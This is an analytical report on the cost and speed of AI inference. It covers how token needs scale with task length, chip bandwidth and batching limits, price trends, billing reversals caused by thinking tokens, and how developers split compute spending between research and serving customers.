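Longer tasks should need more tokens, and AISI tried to find out how many more. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used in a successful run. It reports a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^e, with e between about 0.7 and 1.0

It also gives rounded examples. A task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. These examples don't fit the stated exponents. The table shows what the exponents would predict if a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens and a week had 40 working hours:

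| | One minute | One hour | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's examples | thousands | millions | billions |
| e = 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| e = 1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |

Going from a thousand tokens for a minute of human time to a million for an hour requires an exponent of 1.7, and going from there to a billion for a week requires 1.9. The examples fit an exponent of 1.0 only if read very loosely, for instance as 420,000, 25 million and 1 billion tokens, and no such reading fits 0.7. AISI described the underlying work as forthcoming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, its follow-up paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, gives no exponent for human time in the abstract.

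The difference affects whether agents can do long jobs economically. With an exponent of 1.0, an agent's cost remains a constant fraction of the human cost as tasks get longer. Greenblatt describes this as the normal situation up to some task length, beyond which extra compute brings diminishing returns. With an exponent of 1.7, a job 60 times as long would cost about 1,000 times as much, so people would be cheaper for long enough jobs.

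The horizon results suggest a value between these two. If a budget 20 times as large lets a model complete tasks seven times as long, the exponent is log 20 / log 7, or about 1.5. This measure is stricter because it requires a model to succeed 80% of the time, while the power law uses whichever agent's success took the fewest tokens. The power law may also be too flat because it includes only tasks that some agent solved. The long end of the curve therefore leaves out tasks that need more tokens than evaluators allowed.

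Jorgensen and colleagues explain why benchmark scores rise smoothly even though success rates on single tasks don't. On any one task, the success rate climbs from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets, because the number of tokens that successful runs need varies little on a logarithmic scale. This range differs between tasks, so their combined score rises in a nearly straight line. With repeated attempts instead of longer runs, a task with a low chance of success per attempt becomes solvable only gradually.

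### Safety tests at the budgets attackers could afford

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed that evaluators report capability curves instead of single scores. Brown also wanted companies to account for realistic high-compute use by revising their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Safety testers would then have to consider the largest budget that a plausible user could afford.

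According to Brown's *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides from the same year, tests for help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons usually cost less than $100, but a determined government could easily spend $10 million on inference, at least 100,000 times as much. If the success rate on some dangerous task rose by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending, a model that scored 10% in a $100 test would reach 35% with the government's budget.

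Most evaluators cannot run such tests directly. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation uses 107 tasks with five runs each, which would cost about $5,400 at AISI's average of $10 per run and more than $5 billion at $10 million per run. Time is another obstacle. Brown notes that the only sure way to learn how an agent behaves after a month is to run it for a month. Falling prices will make some of today's unaffordable tests possible, but they will also let attackers afford more compute.

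Evaluators could instead estimate the result of a test with a large compute budget from tests with smaller ones, which Brown also recommends. AISI is developing methods for this and is trying to define a minimum budget at which a test becomes informative. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, compared with up to 27 billion for the full evaluation. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what evaluators need to learn from a safety test.

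## How fast a model can think, and what waiting costs

A long run takes time as well as money. At 100 tokens per second, a model needs five minutes to write 30,000 thinking tokens and almost 12 days to write 100 million. The user's wait depends more on how fast the chips can move data than on how fast they calculate.

### Why each token takes time

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, as Gschwind explains, but each token it writes depends on the one before. For every token, the chips read the active parameters from memory. They also read the *key-value cache*, the stored attention calculations for the earlier text. This sets a lower limit:

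time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth + communication delay

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read from memory per second. Suppose a dense model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 GB, spread over eight Nvidia H100 chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for each chip, or 26.8 for all eight. Reading the parameters once per token takes 2.6 milliseconds, which allows about 380 tokens per second, so 30,000 thinking tokens take at least 78 seconds. The arithmetic for one token would take less than a hundredth of a millisecond at the chips' peak speed.

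### Delays between chips

More chips can share the reading, but they then have to exchange results many times for each token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with a simple formula for this trade-off:

time per token = r / n + 2 × c × (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of chips, r is the time one chip would take to read all the parameters, and c is the delay for sending data from one chip to the next, summed over all the exchanges. Each exchange involves about √n chips in a ring, and the data travels around the ring twice.

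The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. The total is lowest at n = (r / c)^(2/3). Meta's Llama 3 70B, stored at two bytes per parameter, has an r of about 42 milliseconds. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per step, c is 0.32 milliseconds. The model is then fastest on 26 chips, where it writes 234 tokens per second, and adding more chips would slow it down.

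Erdil's full model uses more realistic delays, based on Nvidia's communication software. With these delays, the same language model reaches at most 152 tokens per second, on 24 chips, even with one byte per parameter. Each token takes 6.6 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes only about one millisecond of that. At this speed, 30,000 tokens take 3.3 minutes instead of 78 seconds. Because communication takes so much of the time, doubling memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by at most about 20%.

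Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. The rule agrees well with Google's measurements of its PaLM models, whose best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

Under this rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute and about a third of the parameters writes about 1.8 times as fast, but in MIRI's data it needed 14 to 25 times as many tokens. If it writes them in a single chain, the user waits 8 to 14 times as long. A developer whose users are in a hurry therefore has a reason to spend more on training than the amount given by the formula for compute alone.

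### Serving many users at once

Reading all the parameters to write one token for one user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Providers therefore use *batching*, in which the chips read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each of many users. In Erdil's simplest case, a single chip with short texts, the reading and the arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of:

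bytes per parameter × FLOP per second / (2 × memory bandwidth)

In the ideal case, an H100 could serve about 300 requests at once before extra users slowed anyone down. In practice, each added request slows the others, because it adds its own cache to read and more data for the chips to exchange.

Batching also reduces the speed advantage of a mixture of experts, since different users' tokens need different experts. Kimi K3 uses one in 56 of its experts for each token. If the router chose experts at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 84% of them, so the chips would have to read most of the model.

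Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a recent measurement by MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin system:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 160.9 | 31.9 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests are faster) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
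| Time to write 30,000 tokens | 3.1 minutes | 15.7 minutes |

The busy system produced 61 times as many tokens per second, but each user's output was five times slower. A provider's highest *throughput*, the total output for all users, is therefore a poor guide to *latency*, the wait for one user. Nexithon recommends measuring *goodput*, the number of requests per second that meet every time limit. As load increases, goodput can fall while throughput is still rising.

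The savings from batching shrink as batches grow. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of a medical model in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost per token by a factor of only 2.6.

### The price of speed

Erdil tries different numbers of chips and batch sizes to find the lowest price at which a provider could offer each speed. Along the resulting frontier, a provider must charge more to generate tokens faster. If chips exchanged data without delay, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the price. Real delays make the price rise much more steeply near the top speed.

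For the 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with H100s rented at $2 an hour, two setups in Erdil's model compare as follows. The price in the second column is calculated from the rental cost:

| | Shared server | Fastest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7 | 24 |
| Requests at once | 109 | 1 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 99 | 152 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.37 | $88 |
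| 30,000 tokens | 5.1 minutes, 1 cent | 3.3 minutes, $2.63 |

The last 54% of speed multiplies the price by more than 200. This is an extreme case, because a provider could serve a few more users on the 24 chips with little loss of speed. But the price increase explains why companies rarely sell tokens at the highest speed their hardware allows.

### Long contexts

Batching helps less as the text gets longer, because users share the parameters but each needs a separate cache. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model whose parameters take up 244 GB and whose cache grows by 360 KB per token. A request with 100,000 tokens therefore has a 36 GB cache. With more than about seven such requests, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. At that length, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, however large the batch.

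Memory can also run out. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, which leaves room for 11 of these caches alongside the parameters. Thinking for 30,000 tokens adds almost 11 GB to a cache, so fewer fit. If bandwidth were the only limit, one user would get 96 tokens per second and 11 users would get 42 each.

Newer designs store less for each token. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 KB, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, but does more arithmetic. Providers can also move caches out of the chips' own memory, which SemiAnalysis describes as necessary for long agent conversations. WEKA, which sells storage for this purpose and so had an interest in the result, tested the approach with the cloud provider Nebius by running 512 simultaneous coding sessions on one eight-chip server. According to Nexithon Technologies, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when shared storage was added for the caches.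 The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the extra storage, the system spent 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed.

### Drafting tokens in advance

*Speculative decoding* lets a large model produce several tokens for each reading of its parameters:

- A small, fast model drafts a few tokens.
- The large model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass.
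- The software accepts each drafted token with probability p / q, or always if p is larger than q, where p is the large model's probability for that token and q the small model's.
- At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities.

The correction ensures that the output has exactly the same probabilities as text the large model writes alone, so the user gains speed without losing quality. If the software accepts each token with probability r, a draft of m tokens yields on average:

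(1 − r^m) / (1 − r)

At r = 0.8 and m = 5, a round produces an average of 3.4 tokens. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes 1.5 times as long as generating one token with the large model alone, so the text appears 2.2 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. In the full hardware model, drafting raised the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the price rose only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

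### Chips with faster memory

Some chips keep the parameters in memory built into the processor. Erdil gives a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second for a chip from the company Groq, about 24 times that of an H100. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives 150 terabytes per second for a Groq chip. But the chip in Erdil's comparison holds only about 230 MB, so a 70 GB model needs more than 300 of them. Because of the delays between chips, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware.

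SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that OpenAI and other developers are considering Groq and Cerebras chips for work that needs very fast responses. Providers can also combine types of chip. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the two companies announced a system in which Nvidia chips process the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the response. The companies have not yet published benchmarks for it. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers both kinds of hardware, notes that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

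### How many tokens fit before a deadline

Epoch AI recalls that a few years ago, people considered a model fast enough if it kept up with human reading. For someone who reads 250 words a minute, that is about six tokens per second. Agents and reasoning models made this standard obsolete because they generate most of their tokens before the part the user wants to read.

Deadlines range from milliseconds to hours, depending on the use. In conversation, people typically reply after about 0.2 seconds. Nexithon Technologies gives half a second as an example limit for the first token of a response. Helix, the robot company Figure's 2025 control system for humanoid robots, uses a larger network to interpret the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a small one to update the robot's movements 200 times a second. In the table, the limit for interactive coding is five seconds, taken from the WEKA and Nebius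 test, and the limit for overnight work is eight hours.

| Use | Time available | Tokens at 380 per second | Tokens at 152 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot movement | 0.005 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Robot's view of the scene | about 0.125 seconds | 47 | 19 |
| Spoken reply | 0.2 seconds | 76 | 30 |
| First word of a written reply | 0.5 seconds | 190 | 76 |
| Response while coding | 5 seconds | 1,900 | 760 |
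| Overnight work | 8 hours | 10.9 million | 4.4 million |

Both speeds are for the 70-billion-parameter model. The first comes from the bandwidth limit and the second from Erdil's full calculation. A small model on a robot can be faster, but 5 milliseconds still leaves no room for a chain of thought. A robot can think at length only if a separate, faster controller keeps it moving in the meantime. Voice assistants have a similar problem. SemiAnalysis points out that users of OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, notice any delay immediately.

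A programmer may accept a five-second wait for a small edit and a much longer one for a whole job. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens needs 55 minutes at 152 tokens per second, and more than four hours at 32 tokens per second, the speed of the busy Vera Rubin system. Its tools take more time, which TEAS Bench measures separately. For an overnight job, the limit is more likely to be money or the point at which the agent stops making progress.

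### What people pay to avoid waiting

Companies charge more for fast tokens and less for slow ones. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced output up to 2.5 times as fast at six times the standard price. OpenAI introduced a batch service in 2024 that returns results within 24 hours at half the normal price, and Anthropic and Google followed with the same discount. A provider can run batch requests whenever it has spare capacity.

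The earlier stopping rule, T = 0.043 × V / c, assumed that waiting costs nothing. If each second of waiting costs w dollars and the model writes s tokens per second, the rule becomes:

T = 0.043 × V / (c + w / s)

Suppose the user's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent per second, and a right answer is worth $1. With a standard price of $10 per million tokens and the price ratios above, the best thinking lengths are:

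| Service | Token price per million | Cost of waiting per million | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 tokens per second | $10 | $100 | 390 tokens |
| Fast, 250 tokens per second | $60 | $40 | 430 tokens |
| Batch, with nobody waiting | $5 | $0 | 8,600 tokens |

In the standard service, the user's time costs ten times as much as the tokens. The fast mode is worth buying if waiting costs more than $30 an hour. If the user can do something else in the meantime, the best length of thinking is about 20 times greater. But a batch service suits an agent badly because each step depends on the previous result, so a 500-step run could take 500 days in the worst case.

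Erdil estimated the value of speed from market data by assuming that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power. An exponent of about 3 fitted the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, so doubling the speed would make a token worth eight times as much. Anthropic's fast mode is worth buying for customers whose exponent is above about 2. The estimate assumes that providers choose the most attractive available combination of speed and price. It also describes a typical customer, so individual users may value speed very differently.

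### Parallel attempts

A model can use more compute without a proportional increase in waiting time by making several attempts in parallel. At 380 tokens per second, one chain of 30,000 tokens takes about 79 seconds, while ten parallel attempts of 3,000 tokens each finish in about 8. The server can read the parameters once per step for all ten attempts, so on an idle server they also take much less server time than ten separate runs. On a busy server, they take up places in the batch that other users' requests could have used.

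Running attempts in parallel cannot speed up work that must be done in order, such as following the shuffled cups. In the earlier example where a solution was worth $100, making nine attempts at once also earned almost $13 less per question than checking each attempt before starting the next. If an attempt takes 78 seconds, working in sequence takes 6.8 minutes on average and more than two hours in the worst case, while making all nine at once takes 1.3 minutes. Making nine at once is therefore better if waiting costs more than about $140 an hour.

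A system that runs several attempts at once and waits for all of them takes as long as the longest attempt. Hassid and colleagues shortened the wait by voting among only the first few attempts to finish.

### Capacity is growing faster than computing power

Because inference depends heavily on moving data, a chip's FLOP per second is a poor guide to how many tokens it can produce. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much agent work each chip can handle, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Connections between chips also affect capacity. GB300s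 in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the closely related B300s in groups of eight.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data to produce the growth estimates given earlier. Capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 and 8-bit computing power by a factor of 2.6, so capacity per unit of computing power grew by a factor of about 1.8. The capacity estimate depends on the workload in the model, and chips could rank differently for short questions.

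If the number of tasks stayed constant, 4.6 times the capacity would allow 4.6 times as many tokens per task. On a chart where every tenfold increase in tokens adds ten points, that would add 6.6 points. In practice, growing demand takes up much of the new capacity.

More computing capacity doesn't make a single chain of thought proportionally faster. In Erdil's model, the top speed of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rises only from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At those speeds, 30,000 thinking tokens take at least 4.8 minutes on the V100 and 3.3 minutes on the H100.

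## What records of prices and spending show

Hardware measurements show what it costs to produce a token, while price lists, bills and company accounts show what users pay for an answer and how much developers spend in total. These records cover real products on a scale no experiment could match, but many things change at once, so a falling price may reflect a better model, a cheaper chip or a smaller profit margin.

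### The price of a fixed score

Researchers track the price of thinking by choosing a level of performance and working out what it costs to reach it at different dates. Epoch AI first did this with six benchmarks. It used well-known models' scores as thresholds, such as GPT-3's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and measured how quickly the price of reaching them fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the thresholds, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900.

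That study compared prices per million tokens, so a reasoning model that wrote 30 times as many tokens at the same price would have looked no more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimated a faster decline in *The plunging price of thought*, published for Epoch AI in September 2026. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, they found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter over three years. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after four quarters (0.53⁴), so the cost falls by a factor of about 13 per year.

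The pair found that this fall was four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the cost of lithium batteries. If these figures compare exponential rates, the cost of AI halves every 3.3 months, the cost of sequencing every 13 months and the cost of batteries every five years. However, the AI prices cover a few years, while the other records cover two to eight decades and include slow periods as well as fast ones.

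An example from Epoch AI shows how such a fall can happen. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at low effort. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 because each token had become almost three times as expensive. A threefold fall in eight months equals a fall of about fivefold per year.

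Better chips explain only a small part of the trend. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. That is a factor of about 1.5 per year over nine years, and at that rate a 13-fold improvement takes more than six years. The rest must have come from other changes, such as smaller models that match older large ones, shorter reasoning and more efficient software.

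Competition can also change prices while the underlying cost stays the same. Early reasoning models had far higher prices per token than other models. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the ratio of reasoning model prices to other models' prices fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, mainly because DeepSeek released R1, whose parameters anyone could download.

A price can also fall more slowly than the cost of providing the service. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70%, according to the trade magazine R&D World. If that is right, the cost of serving each dollar of sales fell from 62 cents to less than 30 cents. Price records therefore show what users pay, but they are a poor measure of how much compute a developer saves.

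### The puzzles that cost $3,000 each

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of very expensive thinking. Its high setting cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle in December 2024. If the cost of achieving that score had fallen by 47% per quarter, it would be about $19 per puzzle in December 2026. At Epoch AI's slower range of rates, it would be $30 to $120.

These are projections from general trends, and the price on any one test may not follow them. Bills for the same family of puzzles show how much spending has changed. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) ran eight models on a set of puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. The whole set cost $85.30 with Claude Opus 4.6, the highest bill, and $69.60 with GPT-5.2. Each total is less than 3% of what o3 cost on a single puzzle. These bills don't show what it now costs to match o3's score, because the models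 may have solved fewer puzzles.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate these price falls. Developers often train small models to imitate a large model's reasoning, which is called *distillation*. Distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are often less reliable elsewhere. A user with an unusual problem may therefore have to keep paying for a large model even after small ones match it on benchmarks.

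### When cheaper tokens make a more expensive answer

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a price list tells a buyer which model will cost less. They ran the eight models on nine sets of tasks, including contest mathematics, science questions, programming and open-ended chat. The bill for each query was:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Providers charge for thinking tokens as output, even when users can't see them. The group defined the listed price as the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens, which buyers commonly compare.

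The model with the lower listed price had the higher bill in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), which covered all 28 pairs of eight models on nine tasks. The share ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The group's May 2026 revision covers 12 tasks, including work by agents, and reports an overall share of 32%.

The totals for four of the models in the first version show the cause:

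| | Output price per million tokens | Thinking tokens | Cost of thinking | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 208.7 million | $626 | $643 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 34.1 million | $477 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 91.9 million | $1,103 | $1,169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | 24.2 million | $605 | $768 |

GPT-5.2's output tokens cost 4.7 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Gemini 3 Flash used 6.1 times as many thinking tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest listed price of the eight models, yet running it cost a third less than running Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved one AIME problem by the same method and wrote answers of almost equal length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749.

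To test this explanation, the group recalculated every bill without charging for thinking tokens. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. Thinking tokens therefore account for about 70% of the reversals, and differences in the length of prompts and visible answers account for the rest. For agents, the revised version identifies a second cause, which is that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* also found that token use can cancel a low price. Open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

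In the most extreme price reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite a lower listed price. But Haiku used virtually no thinking tokens in these tests, so the result effectively compares a model that thinks with one that doesn't.

The bills also include the cost of wrong answers as well as right ones. A buyer who can check answers should therefore compare the cost per success on a sample of their own tasks. A sample of someone else's tasks may mislead, because the models' ranking by cost changed from task to task. For example, GPT-5.2 cost about two thirds more than Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of factual questions but a third less on AIME.

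### One question, six bills

A model's thinking length also varies between runs of the same prompt. Chen and colleagues sent each AIME question to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio for a single question was 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini.

This makes the cost of a single query hard to predict. The group's estimates from prompt length were hardly better than assuming the model's average cost every time. Basing the estimate on the five most similar earlier queries reduced the average error by 23%, from 4.0 to 3.1 cents. A router that assigns a thinking budget before the work begins faces the same difficulty.

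The variation matters much less across a large number of queries. For GPT-5 Mini, the typical spread between runs of one question was 38% of the average. If the runs are independent, the relative spread of the total is divided by the square root of their number, so it falls to 3.8% for 100 similar questions and 0.4% for 10,000. A company can therefore forecast its monthly bill fairly well from past use. A hard cap on each request has to leave much more room, because a cap at the average length would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

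### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Developers must pay for training before any sales, then for the compute behind every answer. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public.

| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
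|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.59 |

The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The later revenue comes from an amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The compute figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

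The ratio fell fastest during 2025 and early 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates that it fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. The ratio rose again the next quarter, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to $5 billion spent on short-term computing capacity.

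A falling ratio means sales grew faster than compute, as they should if customers share the cost of training. Higher margins or slower growth in research would also lower the ratio, so the fall doesn't show that each answer took less compute.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. By You's estimate, compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

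### Testing the equal-spending prediction

The theory predicts that spending on inference equals *a* times spending on training, or *a* times all research and development (R&D) spending if larger training runs need proportionally more experiments. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The ratio of inference to R&D compute spending is 0.66, close to the 0.7 that Ord suggested for *a*.

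In 2026 the balance shifted towards research. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of the year, or less than $3 billion, went to serving customers. If the rest all went to R&D, the ratio of spending on serving customers to spending on R&D was below 0.5.

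Both ratios are near the range of 0.5 to 1 from the experiments. This is only weak support for the theory, because a company that spends a third of its budget on inference when it should spend half wastes only about 6% of that budget. Anthropic could therefore have chosen its split for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a race with OpenAI, without much harm showing in its accounts.

Timing also affects the ratio of inference to R&D spending. Research done in one half-year produces models that customers use in the next. If spending grows fourfold each year, it doubles every six months. Inference spending that is 0.5 times R&D spending in the same period is then about 1 times R&D spending six months earlier. The theory compares spending over one model's lifetime, which half-yearly accounts can't show for a company that keeps releasing new models.

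The accounts also divide compute by who pays for it, so a company's own total can leave out some inference on its models. Cloud companies run OpenAI's models on their own chips and sell the output. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue from products that Microsoft hosted, and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. Inference run by cloud companies counts toward the models' lifetime compute but not toward OpenAI's own compute. Within a company, some inference is counted as training, because models generate tokens during reinforcement learning.

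Future commitments are even harder to classify, because a company can often decide after buying capacity whether to use it for research or to serve customers. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. Regular figures with common definitions would allow a better test, particularly if they separated final training runs from experiments and from the tokens that models generate during training.

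### Agents that do research

Coding agents blur the categories further, because an agent that writes code for an experiment at OpenAI uses inference compute to help develop the next model. The software developer Simon Willison describes a chart of the daily cost of coding agents for the median OpenAI researcher, a figure that Epoch AI also tracks. The cost was close to zero in February 2026, about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed near that level into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August.

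At $600 a day, a researcher who uses agents 250 days a year spends $150,000 on them. Every thousand such researchers would spend $150 million, or 0.3% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. The true total could be much higher, because a median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. Still, most research compute probably went to other things, such as training runs and the experiments that the agents helped set up.

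The rise doesn't show how much more research the agents did. A fourfold increase in daily cost could come from more tasks, longer tasks, more thinking on each task or a more expensive model. If agents think longer because each experiment they improve is very valuable, the stopping rule justifies the increase. Under the rule for dividing spending, this work would count with training, since its cost doesn't grow with the number of customers.

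### How much progress came from longer thinking

These records bear on a dispute about the future cost of AI. Ord argued in October 2025 that reasoning models had improved mostly by thinking for longer, which, unlike training, adds a cost every time a model is used. A company whose answers need 30 times as many tokens pays 30 times as much for each answer, however many it sells.

Ord's evidence came from comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the older version of Sonnet that he assumed it was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens and drew a line through them. The older model's score was slightly below the line. Because this gap compares the two models at the same number of tokens, Ord attributed it to better training, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

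| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's division of the gain between training and extra tokens is questionable. The older model had not learned to use thousands of thinking tokens well, so it probably would not have gained 28 points by writing more. The improvement required both the training and the extra tokens, but Ord's method attributes their combined effect entirely to the tokens. His figures do show that a user has to pay for the extra tokens, since most of the gain disappears if the model answers briefly. They cover only one pair of models, both much older than those now on sale.

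Ord also compared the two panels of the o1 chart. As Epoch AI recounts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That corresponds to a = 2, but only for the reinforcement-learning stage, which was then a small part of all training. The estimate is also sensitive to how one reads the chart, since Ord rounded the ratio of the slopes to one half, and using the scores as given yields about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

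In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that users often have to pay for long outputs, and that for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, extra inference is frequently a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning. But it disputes how long the high costs last. In its example, an AI system can first copy the web interface of a complex economic model at an expense of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

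Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. The chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and developers have probably improved reinforcement learning since o1. In one later comparison at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope.

If a task takes thirty times as many tokens, falling prices would offset the increase in about 16 months at Roodman and Emberson's rate. At a factor of 5 per year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, it would take 25 months. A company automating routine work could then get the same performance at the old price, which is a short wait, but this doesn't help someone who always needs the best available model. If each new generation thinks far longer than the last, the price of the best results can keep rising even as last year's results become much cheaper.

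Part of the fall in price also comes from developers spending more on training to make each answer cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 per year. The falling price of reaching a fixed score therefore doesn't show whether the total cost of progress is falling, or how much of that cost has moved from inference to training.

Greenblatt objects to treating all growth in inference as evidence for Ord's view, since agents now take on larger jobs. He measures the cost of the AI's work as a fraction of what a person would charge. Suppose a skilled worker earns $100 an hour and a model does an hour-long job for $5. If the next model does a ten-hour job for $50, the total is ten times as high but still 5% of what the worker would charge. Progress of this kind can continue without making AI less competitive. If the next model needs $500 for the ten-hour job, the fraction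 rises to 50%, and another such step would make the worker cheaper.

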